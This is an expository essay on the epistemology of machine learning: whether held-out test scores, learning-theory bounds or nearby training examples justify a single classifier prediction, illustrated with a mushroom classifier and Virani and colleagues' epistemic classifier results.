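# Whether Training Examples Justify Individual Model Predictions Under the i.i.d. Assumption

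## What it means for training examples to justify a prediction

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples whose correct answers people already have, so that the model can supply answers for new cases. A classifier is a model whose answers are categories. Suppose developers fit a classifier to a large collection of mushroom photographs labelled "edible" or "poisonous", then test it on 10,000 others, and it mislabels 2% of them. A forager now photographs a mushroom in the woods, and the classifier labels the picture "edible". She looks up the twelve training photographs most similar to hers, and all twelve show edible mushrooms.

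The 2% figure and the twelve photographs justify believing this label only if something else connects them to the mushroom in her hand. The 2% figure describes a large number of mushrooms that don't include hers. The photographs also show other mushrooms, which are close to hers only by a measure of similarity that a programmer chose.

The inference is much older than computers. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley drew up in 1693 from a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau. Halley counted 445 people aged forty and 436 aged forty-one, which puts a forty-year-old's chance of dying within the year at about 2%. He used such figures to price annuities, each of which paid out for as long as one particular buyer lived.

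### Training and testing a model

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, sets out the standard protocol. An input *X* is whatever the model receives, here the pixels of a photograph, and a label *Y* is the correct answer. The learning program gets a training set of such pairs and returns a rule *h*, which assigns a label to every possible input. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, as Hardt and Recht describe it, read images of 20 by 20 pixels, computed a weighted sum of the pixel values, and put each image in one of two classes depending on whether the sum was positive. It found its rule by adjusting the weights whenever it misclassified a training image. Modern neural networks have many layers of such sums, and training them still consists of adjusting weights to reduce error on the examples.

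The theory assumes that the examples come from a distribution, *p(X, Y)*, which gives the probability of drawing each kind of input and label together. It reflects, for example, how often people photograph chanterelles, how often they do so in bad light, and how often the thing in the picture is poisonous. The expected error of *h* is the probability that *h* mislabels a new draw from this distribution. Because nobody knows the distribution, developers have to estimate the expected error from data.

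Training examples are a poor source for that estimate. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training photograph makes no mistakes on its own training set, because each photograph is most similar to itself. Developers therefore keep a batch of labelled examples, the held-out test set, out of training. Seldin explains its value by imagining that one example is swapped for a fresh one. Swapping a training example might change the rule the program returns, while swapping a held-out example would not. Held-out cases and new cases are therefore interchangeable with respect to the finished rule, so the average error on the held-out cases is an unbiased estimate of the expected error. For the mushroom classifier, 200 mistakes in 10,000 held-out cases put the expected error between about 1.7% and 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

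If the developers had tried several models on the same 10,000 photographs and kept the one with the fewest mistakes, its score would partly reflect luck, even if the photographs were labeled a test set. They would need fresh photographs to get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

### Independent and identically distributed cases

All this assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, state this assumption in two parts: the same unknown distribution governs the data and the new cases, and the probability of meeting any one case does not depend on what the other cases are.

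An urn holds 49 white balls and one black. If we put each ball back and shake the urn before drawing again, every draw has a 1 in 50 chance of black and no draw affects another, so the draws are i.i.d. If we leave each ball out, the draws do affect one another, since once the black ball is out all the rest must be white. Yet the black ball is as likely to turn up fortieth as first. These dependent draws are still exchangeable, which means that reordering any sequence of results doesn't change its joint probability. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable too, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, notes that learning theory can assume exchangeability instead, and calls this only a slight weakening.

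Seldin distinguishes two ways in which the i.i.d. assumption can fail, one of which is that the data may not be independent. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs were 50 shots each of 200 mushrooms, and the classifier got four of those mushrooms wrong in every shot. The test error is still 2%, but it is now based on roughly 200 independent cases instead of 10,000, and the expected error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

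The new cases may also come from a different distribution, which is called distribution shift. For example, the developers may have collected their photographs in Denmark, while the forager is in Oregon, where a poisonous species looks just like an edible Danish one. However large the test set, its error rate then estimates the error rate in Denmark rather than in Oregon. Sometimes the predictions cause the shift. Seldin gives the example of a program that forecasts congestion on a network link. Its forecasts become false once engineers use them to reroute the traffic.

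Concern about a changing world dates back to the early mathematics of probability. In 1703, as Shafer relates, Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that if he had seen the younger of two people outlive the older 1,000 times, and the reverse 500 times, he could safely take the first outcome to be twice as probable. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", and that no number of recorded deaths sets a limit on how things may vary later. Shafer largely sides with Leibniz. He observes that the data sets on which researchers compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before use. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, answer that some real tasks fit well enough, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the theory allows for slow change. Both sides could be right about their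 own examples. Shuffling makes the training and test photographs alike, but it doesn't ensure that photographs taken next year will resemble them.

### Accurate, true and justified

Three claims about the forager's case are easy to confuse. The first is that the classifier is accurate overall, which concerns a rule and a distribution. The second is that this prediction is true, which concerns one mushroom. The third is that this prediction is justified, which concerns how the available evidence bears on believing it.

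Justification here means what makes it reasonable to believe something, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives two examples. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope told him so has a true belief but no justification. A physicist of the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, and whose colleagues all accepted them, was plausibly justified in believing a theory that Einstein later showed to be wrong. Similarly, if a different person were given the classifier's label for each of the 10,000 test photographs, along with the overall error rate and nothing else, the 200 people with wrong labels would have exactly the same reasons to believe them as the 9,800 with right ones, so the 200 would be justified if the 9,800 were.

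Accuracy also differs from justification because new information can remove a justification without changing the error rate. Philosophers call such information a defeater. In a standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a widget looks blue, which is a good reason to think it is blue until one learns that a blue light is shining on it, though the widget may still be blue. Likewise, if the forager learns of the poisonous lookalike in Oregon, her reason for believing the label is weakened or gone, even though the classifier's expected error on the Danish distribution is still 2% and her mushroom may still be edible.

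Suppose the forager never hears of the lookalike. If her mushroom is in fact the edible kind, she is in much the same position as Henry, the standard example, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. On the usual view, Henry is justified in believing that he sees a barn, and his belief is true, but he got lucky without knowing it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that relying on a model can involve this kind of luck even when the model is reliable, if it depends on the wrong features. For example, a classifier might recognize edible mushrooms by the wicker baskets people photograph them in, and it could score well as long as the baskets kept appearing in the photos.

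Papers on machine learning sometimes differ on what is being justified. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification largely as showing that a model is reliable. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019) apply it to the single output, which they read as a belief of the form "input *x* is of class *y*". They start from the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief but drop the requirement of truth, arguing that it might not be practical to make knowledge depend on the actual truth. They also deny that a high average score justifies an individual output. A dispute over that claim is about the forager's question, which need not arise in deciding whether to approve the model for sale.

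A justified belief also doesn't settle what to do. A poisonous mushroom labelled "edible" and an edible one labelled "poisonous" each count as one mistake in the 2%. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000, so calling has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. If the chance is 1 in 100, a householder may well be justified in believing that there is no fire, but should still call. Similarly, it could be foolish for the forager to eat a mushroom despite having excellent grounds for believing it is edible.

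### Inferring a rule and inferring the next case

One might argue from the training photographs to a general rule, *h*, and then from *h* and the picture of her mushroom to a label. Or one might argue directly from case to case, that those twelve were edible and so this one is too. The claim that *h* labels every mushroom correctly is much stronger than the claim that it labels the next one correctly. The stronger claim is already false, with 200 counterexamples, but the weaker one is consistent with all of them and may be well worth believing. So someone can hold that examples justify a prediction without holding that they justify a general claim.

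How far the two inferences differ in practice is disputed. A nearest-neighbour method seems to go straight to the case: it waits for the new photograph, finds the training photographs most similar to it and takes a majority vote of their labels. Harman and Kulkarni point out that such a method still defines a function from inputs to labels, and hence a rule, as does any neural network with fixed weights. Shafer considers prediction in which the correct label arrives after each case and the program revises its rule every time. Each rule then serves once, and he wonders whether finding a rule that one immediately discards is induction at all. (Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, has a separate term, "transduction", for inference that also draws on information about which new cases have come up.)

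Harman and Kulkarni are right about the mathematics, but the existence of a function does not make it anyone's reason for a classification. The forager can cite her twelve photographs without having an opinion on how the same method would label a photograph from the far side of the woods. Harman and Kulkarni themselves say that the training data and the features of the new case together support a classification. These support one label on one input, even if the method uses a rule to reach that label.

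### The closed-world assumption

Anyone who expects the 2% from the test set to hold in the woods makes what machine-learning researchers call the closed-world assumption, which they define in different ways. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the assumption that test inputs come i.i.d. from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the assumption that inputs belong to the same categories as the training set. *Open Horizons* (2025) illustrates the idea with CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten fixed classes from airplane to truck. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning* (2025) requires all classes and distributions to be "known and fixed", although in the standard theory the distribution is fixed but unknown.

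If the forager photographs an ordinary mushroom at night with a flash, the classes stay the same but the distribution may change, which would break only the assumption about distributions. If she photographs a ceramic garden toadstool, she breaks the assumption about classes as well. The classifier will still assign one of its two labels, and Yang and colleagues report that classifiers trained in a closed world can place such inputs in a familiar class with high confidence. The 2% carries over only if new inputs share both the distribution and the classes of the training data.

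Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that no model can generalize to a distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution. But the held-out test cannot establish the assumption, because the developers took the test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs.

### Four views and four questions

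On the reliability view, which Harman and Kulkarni defend for inductive methods in general, the forager's belief is justified because the method that produced the label has been shown to be rarely wrong. On the local-support view, which Virani and colleagues develop, the labels of the training examples near her photograph justify the belief. A third view holds that the belief is justified by facts about the domain, such as that mushrooms of one species share both their looks and their chemistry, and that counts of examples justify nothing without such facts. The fourth view, which draws on Hume's argument about induction, holds that assuming the new mushroom is i.i.d. with the old ones already assumes what needed to be justified.

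These views differ on whether a guarantee about the average case covers a single case, given that any one mushroom belongs to many groups with different error rates. They also differ on when closeness to a training example is evidence about a new input and when it is an artefact of how closeness is measured. Finally, they differ on what makes a new input count as i.i.d. with the training data, whether anyone can tell beforehand, and how much justification, if any, remains when the input is not i.i.d.

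## The view that a prediction is justified by the reliability of the method

On the reliability view, a classifier's prediction is justified the way many of our beliefs are, by coming from a source that has usually been right. A nurse can read a fever off a thermometer without knowing how the sensor works, and an experienced picker may recognize a chanterelle without being able to say how. Similarly, examples give us grounds for trusting a classification method, and on this view those grounds justify each prediction it makes.

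### The argument written out

The inference from the method's reliability to the correctness of an individual prediction is a statistical syllogism: most Fs are G, this is an F, so this is probably G.

1. The classifier mislabelled 200 of the 10,000 held-out photographs.
2. Those photographs are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and the developers had settled on the classifier before they tested it.
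3. So, with 95% confidence, the classifier mislabels at most 3.4% of draws from that distribution.
4. The forager's photograph is another draw from the same distribution.
5. She has no other information that bears on whether this label is right.
6. So the label is probably right, and she is justified in believing it.

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or what the distribution looks like, and anyone with a fresh batch of labelled photographs can check the third premise. The fifth premise is more vulnerable because she has at least seen the photograph. Whether an average applies to a single case despite that needs a separate argument.

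The argument doesn't use the training photographs. If the developers had found the same rule without them, the same test would support it equally well. So in this version the held-out examples justify the prediction, and the training examples matter only because they led the developers to a rule that passed. Showing that the training examples themselves help justify the prediction requires a stronger theorem.

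### From the test score to the expected error

The third premise rests on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Seldin gives the proof, applied here to the mushroom classifier. For each of the *n* held-out photographs, let *Z* be 1 if the classifier mislabels it and 0 if not, so the test error is the average of the *Z*s.

1. Every *Z* has the same expected value, *L*, which is the classifier's expected error. This step uses identical distribution. It also requires that the developers didn't use these photographs to choose the classifier.
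2. Suppose the test error exceeds *L* by ε or more. Then for any positive number λ, the quantity e^(λ × the sum of all the *Z* − *L*) is at least e^(λnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given value with a probability of at most its mean divided by that value (Markov's inequality). This bounds the chance of such an excess, with no assumption about how the draws are related.
3. The exponential of a sum is a product of *n* factors, one per photograph. Replacing the mean of the product by the product of the means is legitimate because the draws are independent.
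4. Each *Z* lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the mean of each factor at or below e^(λ²/8).
5. The chance of an excess is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²). The same reasoning covers a test error that is too low, so the chance of a miss by ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

If we set that chance to 5% and *n* to 10,000, then ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The expected error is then within about 1.4 percentage points of the observed 2%, between 0.6% and 3.4%. The range given earlier, 1.7% to 2.3%, is narrower because it comes from an approximation that takes account of how rare the errors were. Hoeffding's inequality does not use that information. A sharper inequality in Seldin's textbook does, and it gives roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, because *n*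 is under a square root.

The forager's photograph appears nowhere in this derivation. Identical distribution has to come in a second time, at the fourth premise, and no number of test photographs can supply it. (Tests for whether new inputs match the old ones do exist, but they need data from the woods.)

Independence matters just as much. Seldin warns that without it the average may never approach the expected error. In an extreme case, where the test set is one photograph copied 10,000 times, the test error is either 0% or 100%, and adding more copies doesn't change it. Some kinds of dependence are harmless, though. If the developers drew their test photographs at random from a finite archive without putting any back, the draws would be dependent, but Hoeffding showed that the same bound would still hold for the error rate in the archive.

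The 95% is the share of possible test sets whose score would fall within the margin. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, stresses that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample, and that an unrepresentative sample may mislead us however carefully we drew it. The developers therefore need a statistical syllogism to get from "most test sets are representative" to "this one is". So the view uses the same form of inference for both the test set and the mushroom. Anyone who rejects it for the mushroom, on the ground that frequencies never bear on single cases, will have trouble explaining why the test score is evidence of anything.

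### Why training error needs a stronger bound

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a rule's score on the photographs that helped to select it, because that score is partly luck. Seldin's example shows how far training error can fall below expected error even when every draw is i.i.d. Suppose we want to predict from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on even or odd dates. There are 2*n* students, we see *n* of them, and we allow every assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers as a candidate rule. Some rule will fit all the students we have seen but do no better than a coin toss on the rest, so its expected error is at least 25% even though its training error is zero.

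The remedy is a uniform convergence bound, which holds for every candidate rule at once and therefore for whichever one the program picks. With *M* candidates, the chance that at least one has an observed error below its expected error by ε or more is at most *M* times the bound for a single rule, or *M*e^(−2nε²). With 95% confidence, no rule's expected error exceeds its observed error by more than √(ln(20*M*) / 2*n*). For 10,000 photographs, that margin is 1.2 percentage points with one candidate, 2.2 with a thousand, and 2.9 with a million, so it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. But in the birthday example, the number of candidates doubles with every student, and the bound is useless because the margin is above 80 points.

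Developers don't have to divide the 5% risk equally among the candidate rules either. If they expect a certain kind of rule to do well, they may assign it more of the risk, provided they decide this before seeing the data. The margin for that kind of rule then shrinks, while the margins for the others grow. Background knowledge can therefore inform the guarantee without having to be correct, because a bad guess only makes the bound looser.

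Most classes of rules are infinite, so counting the rules won't work. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class can label a given set of points. For example, infinitely many rules divide a plane by a straight line through a fixed origin, but they can produce at most six of the eight possible labellings of three points, and the number of labellings grows only in proportion to the number of points. When the count grows this slowly, the training error of every rule in the class converges to its expected error.

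Limiting the class of rules makes a good fit informative. A class that could match any labelling would have fit the training photographs even if a mushroom's looks had nothing to do with its chemistry. But if the class would probably have failed to fit arbitrary labels, its success is evidence of a real pattern, and the training examples do support the rule.

This support isn't available for the models people now use most. Grote and colleagues point out that deep learning often searches classes with no effective limit. A deep network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new data. Since our classifier is presumably such a network, the forager can infer very little from its low training error and must again rely on the held-out test.

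### Learning theory as an account of reliable reasoning

Harman and Kulkarni take results of this kind to answer part of the old problem of induction, the part that asks what we can establish about induction without first observing the world. The bounds hold in the worst case, whatever the distribution, so long as there is one and both the data and the new cases come from it independently. Picking the rule with the fewest errors from a limited class is, they say, a form of enumerative induction, the familiar inference from observed cases to the rest. What has usually seemed a mere habit of mind turns out to have a provable success rate under stated conditions. (The proof bounds the gap between observed and expected error. It doesn't promise that the class contains a good rule, and by the no-free-lunch theorems no method does well on every distribution.)

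When the philosopher Michael Strevens asked what was left of evidential support in science on such an account, they answered that the data and the features of a new case together support its classification. They call this one kind of evidential support, don't claim that all induction works this way, and concede to their critics that scientists also want explanations. A juror deciding on guilt would struggle to use the theory, because it requires past verdicts already marked as correct or incorrect. It suits mushroom photographs much better, because the same question comes up thousands of times and experts can supply the answers.

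The theory can also be applied to a particular set of cases. Suppose the forager comes home with thirty photographs. The usual procedure derives a rule from the training photographs and applies it to each of the thirty. Under transduction, in Vapnik's sense, the program uses the thirty unlabelled photographs from the start, and its goal is only to label those thirty well. It doesn't need to determine what label a thirty-first would get. If the thirty fall into two tight clusters, for example, the program can avoid drawing a boundary through the middle of one.

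Shafer suggests clarifying transduction by way of on-line prediction, his case of a rule that is used only once. Harman and Kulkarni reply that this isn't what Vapnik meant, because in transduction the learner never receives the correct answers for the new cases. They seem to be right about the usage. Transduction also brings the reliability view a little closer to the forager's question, since the error that matters is the error among her thirty mushrooms rather than across the whole distribution. But that error is still an average, so even if she knew that exactly one of the thirty labels was wrong, she wouldn't know which one.

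Shafer's more damaging comment is that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds require "such cosmic sample sizes" that they explain little about why the methods succeed. The bound in Seldin's textbook supports this. Even for straight lines through a fixed origin, one of the simplest classes, it leaves a margin of nearly 11 percentage points with 10,000 training examples. Shafer thinks the methods Vapnik favoured succeed because of the choice of features, the aspects of each case that the prediction uses. He adds that a change in the distribution of inputs may do little harm if the relation between features and labels stays stable. Harman and Kulkarni agree that choosing features is crucial, and call it "much more an art than a science".

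If so, the theorem about training error doesn't identify what makes a method good, and it does little to justify actual predictions. This doesn't affect the held-out test. Its margin is 1.4 points however much skill went into designing the features, because the test doesn't require an explanation of why the classifier succeeds.

Shafer also describes a method that doesn't need the distribution, which he calls defensive forecasting. A forecaster who learns each outcome before giving the next probability can choose probabilities that pass the statistical tests, no matter how the outcomes arise. This doesn't help the forager much, since she would need an expert to identify each mushroom before she asked about the next. Forecasts that pass the tests may also be uninformative. If 30% of the mushrooms in the woods are poisonous, a forecaster who gives every mushroom a 30% chance of being poisonous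 will look well calibrated by a simple count.

### What "reliable" can mean

So far "reliable" has meant accurate on the distribution that supplied the test photographs. Grote and colleagues describe other uses. A model is robust if its accuracy holds up under changes one could reasonably expect, such as a new phone camera or a wet autumn. How much loss of accuracy is tolerable depends on how harmful mistakes are. Some writers judge reliability by a model's internal workings, and wouldn't call a classifier reliable if it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, however well it scored. Others look at the people and institutions around the model, since a doctor or a mycologist combines its output with her own judgement. Only accuracy on the test distribution follows from the Hoeffding calculation. Much of the disagreement over whether reliability justifies predictions comes from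 people treating that accuracy as evidence of reliability in a more demanding sense, without any new evidence.

The most developed of the broader accounts is computational reliabilism. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, adapts it from the process reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On the simplest version of Goldman's view, the forager could be justified even if nobody had ever tested the classifier, provided it was in fact accurate. Durán doesn't take a system's reliability for granted. He asks what entitles us to credit a system with it, and answers with three families of "reliability indicators":

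- technical robustness, which includes validation against data and the past success of the same algorithms;
- scientific practice, which covers the expertise of the people involved and the fit between the system's output and established knowledge;
- social construction, by which he means the debate through which a community comes to accept a system's results.

None of these requires anyone to follow the network's internal calculations. Durán, in *Beyond transparency*, calls the position externalist for that reason.

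Durán uses a case from 2016 to argue that accuracy isn't enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán reads this as sorting about 95% of the faces correctly, but strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorized the photographs. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing, on the basis of facial traits, that anyone is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any accepted theory of it.

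Durán's verdict is surely right, but someone who thinks a track record alone can justify a prediction could accept it. The test supported the claim that a new photograph from the same two collections would be assigned to the correct one. "This person is a criminal" is a claim about people outside the collections, and the test photographs weren't a sample of those people. On this reading, the case shows how narrow a test result is, and accuracy on the right distribution might still be sufficient. If Durán wants established science to back the output even when the distribution is right, he comes much closer to the view that facts about the domain justify the prediction.

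Durán allows that his indicators come in degrees and change over time, but he doesn't say how to weigh them when they conflict. Grote and colleagues object that some of them presuppose settled standards for using a model's output, which machine learning tends to unsettle. Judges, for instance, disagree about how far to rely on risk scores. Computational reliabilism may then assume what it was supposed to provide. This objection seems less serious for mushrooms, because mycologists agreed on how to identify species long before classifiers existed. But all three families of indicators concern the classifier, so two foragers with different photographs would get the same answer from them.

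### Whether reliability is enough to act on

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why reliabilism is not enough*, argue that most people are already reliabilists about machine learning without having thought about it, which would explain why they adopt systems that nobody can explain. Smart and colleagues object that deploying a model in high-stakes settings also requires moral justification, which a good success rate doesn't provide. They propose surrounding the model's outputs with robust human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper".

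A reliabilist can accept all of this. A poison centre that treated patients based only on the classifier's output could be acting wrongly even if all its beliefs about mushrooms were justified. The objection is to treating reliability as sufficient grounds for action, so it does not refute the six-step argument.

A stronger version of the objection draws on *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which argues that because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences, the people responsible for a system can't simply assume its results are correct. They have to assess its trustworthiness. This counts against the simple externalist position that a method's reliability is enough even if no one has examined it, but not against the syllogism, because the syllogism's first premise is the result of such an assessment.

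### Whether a track record can show reliability

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, disputes the third premise. He allows that scientists may be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that past performance alone ("brute inductive considerations") cannot be what justifies them.

He argues, in part, that training often yields many networks with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. He adds that rare kinds of input may be common when taken together, so even a large test set misses many of them. If developers could see which principles a network follows, they might discard the bad ones, but deep networks are too opaque for that. He also argues that we can't trust them as we trust other instruments or experts. Early astronomers didn't understand their lenses, but a telescope works by a physical process that stays the same whatever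 anyone believes about it. An expert has reasons that other experts can examine. On his account, a deep network offers neither a stable process of that kind nor reasons that experts can examine.

The point about rare inputs is weaker than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of inputs, including those with many rare kinds, because each mistake counts as 1 however strange the photograph. If 1% of photographs show something unusual, then about 1% of the test photographs do too, and the errors on them are already counted in the 2%. Rare inputs are a problem for the bound only if they are more common in the woods than in the test set, or if some mistakes are far more serious than others.

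The comparison with telescopes isn't decisive either, because a trained network with fixed weights, like a lens, always gives the same output for the same input. A better contrast might be that we know how to generalize from tests of an ordinary instrument to untested conditions. If a thermometer reads correctly at 20 and 30 degrees, we can expect it to read correctly at 25, but a network that labels two photographs correctly may still mislabel a third that seems to lie between them.

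The serious problem is that equally good networks can disagree, even when the i.i.d. assumption holds. Suppose the developers train a second network that also has an expected error of 2%. The two might give different labels to as many as 4% of photographs. Because there are only two labels, exactly one network is wrong on each of those photographs, so their average error rate on them is 50%. If the forager's photograph is among them, the first network labels it "edible" and the second "poisonous", even though their track records are identical. Learning this would defeat her justification, although the first network's expected error would still be 2%. If she hasn't learned of the disagreement, the syllogism still holds, but it would be prudent for her to ask whether there is one.

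Duede concludes that deep learning calls for a new kind of justification, and hopes that experiments on the behaviour of networks will supply it. Grote and colleagues note that he doesn't say what this justification would look like, beyond better tools for interpreting networks. They also mention a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman to keep the track record but measure it only over inputs similar to the one in question. This would directly address the worry about disagreement, since a network could be excellent overall but poor on photographs like the forager's. But few test cases will be similar. If twelve of the held-out photographs were close to the forager's and the classifier had labelled all twelve correctly, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 22% on such photographs.

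## The view that nearby training examples justify a prediction

On the local-support view, the forager's evidence is the twelve photographs she looked up, which the argument from reliability doesn't use. Virani and colleagues deny that a high average score can justify an individual output, and they look for the justification in the training examples around each input.

Suppose the mushroom classifier errs on 0.1% of clear photographs and on 48% of dim ones, and 4% of all photographs are dim. Its expected error is still about 2%, but anyone who relied on that figure for a dim photograph would greatly underestimate the chance of a mistake. *Decomposing A Neural Learner* (Bi, 2026) gives a similar artificial example. A network is 74% accurate overall, but the inputs predict the labels only in the middle of the input space, so its accuracy is very different there than elsewhere.

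Besides the 2% figure, the forager has evidence from the photograph itself, and the local-support view is a proposal about how to use that evidence.

### How an epistemic classifier works

Virani and colleagues call their method an epistemic classifier. It leaves the trained network as it is and adds a check on each output.

1. The program runs the new photograph through the network and records its activations, the numbers that the units of a layer produce, in one or more chosen layers. A training photograph is a neighbour in a layer if its activations there are close to those of the new photograph. "Close" can mean within a fixed radius ε or among the *k* nearest.
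2. The support in each layer is the set of labels that the neighbours carry. It records which labels occur but not how often.
3. The justification is the union of these sets. If any chosen layer has no neighbours, the justification is empty.
4. The program compares the network's label with the justification. If the justification contains that label and no other, the verdict is "I know". If it contains that label along with others, the verdict is "I may know". If it doesn't contain that label, the verdict is "I don't know".

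Suppose a layer turns each photograph into a single number. The edible training photographs have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the poisonous ones 6, 7 and 8. The forager's photograph, which the network labels "edible", has the value 2.5. With a radius of 1, its neighbours are the photographs at 2 and 3, both edible, so the verdict is "I know". With a radius below 0.5, it has no neighbours, and the verdict is "I don't know". With a radius of 3.5 or more, its neighbours include the poisonous photograph at 6, and the verdict is "I may know". If a second layer places one poisonous photograph within the radius, the union of the two layers' neighbours contains both labels and the verdict is "I may know", whatever the neighbours in the first layer.

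As the radius shrinks to zero, every input gets "I don't know" because no neighbourhood contains any examples. As it grows without limit, every input gets "I may know" because every neighbourhood contains every class. Virani and colleagues choose the radius in between that yields "I know" most often on a set of validation images. They don't choose it for accuracy, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that examples within the radius share a label, and this has to be tested.

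Using the *k* nearest examples avoids empty neighbourhoods, but those examples can be far away. A photograph with the value 20 has no neighbours within a radius of 1. Its three nearest examples, at 8, 7 and 6, are all poisonous, so if the network labels it "poisonous", the verdict is "I know", even though the nearest example is 12 units away.

Each verdict also covers cases with different evidence. "I don't know" applies both to a photograph with no neighbours and to one whose neighbours all contradict the network's label, although in the second case the forager has a positive reason to think the label is wrong. "I know" can rest on a single neighbour. If we treat neighbours as random draws from photographs like hers, one edible neighbour is compatible, at 95% confidence, with 95% of such photographs showing poisonous mushrooms. So if "I know" turns out to be right nearly all the time, the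 number of neighbours can't fully explain why, and much of the explanation must lie in how the network arranges the examples.

### Results on normal and attacked images

Virani and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, two of them collections of images. For handwritten digits, they used a small network with 96% test accuracy. For German traffic signs, which they sorted into eight kinds, they used one with 97.4% test accuracy. In both cases they looked for neighbours in the last two layers they considered useful, close to the output. For comparison, they also accepted or rejected predictions based on the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top label. The confidence threshold they used accepted a similar share of normal images to the neighbour method.

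They then repeated the test on images with adversarial noise, which are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to make the network err. The table gives the share of images that each method accepted and, in brackets, the share of accepted images that were labelled correctly. The two methods that use neighbours accept an image by returning "I know".

| Images | Network's confidence | *k* nearest examples | Fixed radius |
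|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 62% (99.8%) | 67% (99.9%) | 59% (99.7%) |
| Digits, attacked | 85% (2.6%) | 22% (2.8%) | 0% |
| Traffic signs, normal | 47% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 49% (99.9%) |
| Traffic signs, attacked | 63% (6.4%) | 41% (9.9%) | 14% (1.5%) |

On normal digits, fixed-radius support separates good predictions from bad ones. The network was right on 99.7% of the images labelled "I know" and on 90.7% of the rest, so the label adds information about the individual input that the overall accuracy of 96% doesn't provide. The method also abstains where it should. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the largest share of points it could label "I know" fell from nearly 100% to 44% as the researchers increased the overlap between the clusters.

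But the network's confidence separates right from wrong predictions on normal digits just as well. The network was right on 99.8% of the digits that the confidence threshold accepted and 89.9% of the rest. Looking up the neighbours therefore added almost nothing to the confidence score while the i.i.d. assumption held, but it helped when the assumption failed. On attacked digits, the confidence threshold accepted 85% of the images, nearly all of them misclassified, while fixed-radius support accepted none. On attacked time series from a synthetic data set, fixed-radius support accepted 34% of the series, and the network was right on 94% of those. The confidence threshold accepted 24%, of which the network got 56% right.

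To infer "this mushroom is probably edible" from "all the neighbours are edible", the forager needs the premise that photographs this close usually share a label. The neighbours don't establish that premise, since they are the same whether it is true or false. The test supports it, because 99.7% of the labels with unanimous support were right. This is the kind of track record the reliability view relies on, but limited to inputs with a certain kind of neighbourhood. So the local-support view seems to need the reliability view, though its defenders can still argue that the narrower record is the better one to use.

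### Unanimous support for wrong labels

The result on attacked traffic signs is a problem for this view. Fixed-radius support returned "I know" for 14% of the 12,630 test images, or about 1,770, and the network mislabeled roughly 1,740 of those. In each of these mislabeled cases, every training example near the image had the same wrong label that the network gave. Labels without unanimous support were right more often (9.2% of the time), so on these images unanimous support was a sign that the label was wrong.

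The definitions permit this, because Virani and colleagues don't require knowledge to be true. Any fallible justification will sometimes support a false belief, as it did for the 200 people who got wrong labels in the held-out test, but 98% of the people with the same evidence were right. When 98.5% of the people with a given kind of evidence are wrong, it is hard to see how that evidence could make the belief reasonable for anyone who knows the error rate.

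A defender can reply that support justifies a prediction only when the input is drawn from the training distribution, and attacked images are not. On normal traffic signs, "I know" was right 99.9% of the time. The forager's question is also about i.i.d. inputs. The reply is fair, but it excludes the only setting in which support did better than the network's confidence.

It also makes the value of support depend on how common attacks are. The figures above imply that about 0.4% of "I know" verdicts are wrong if one traffic sign in a hundred is attacked, and 22% if half are. Confidence does much worse in the second case, at 54%. A driver who sees only the verdict and the neighbouring examples can't tell how common attacks are.

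The problem can occur without an attacker. A photograph of Oregon's poisonous lookalike would presumably be close to photographs labeled edible in every layer, so the forager would get a confident prediction that it is edible.

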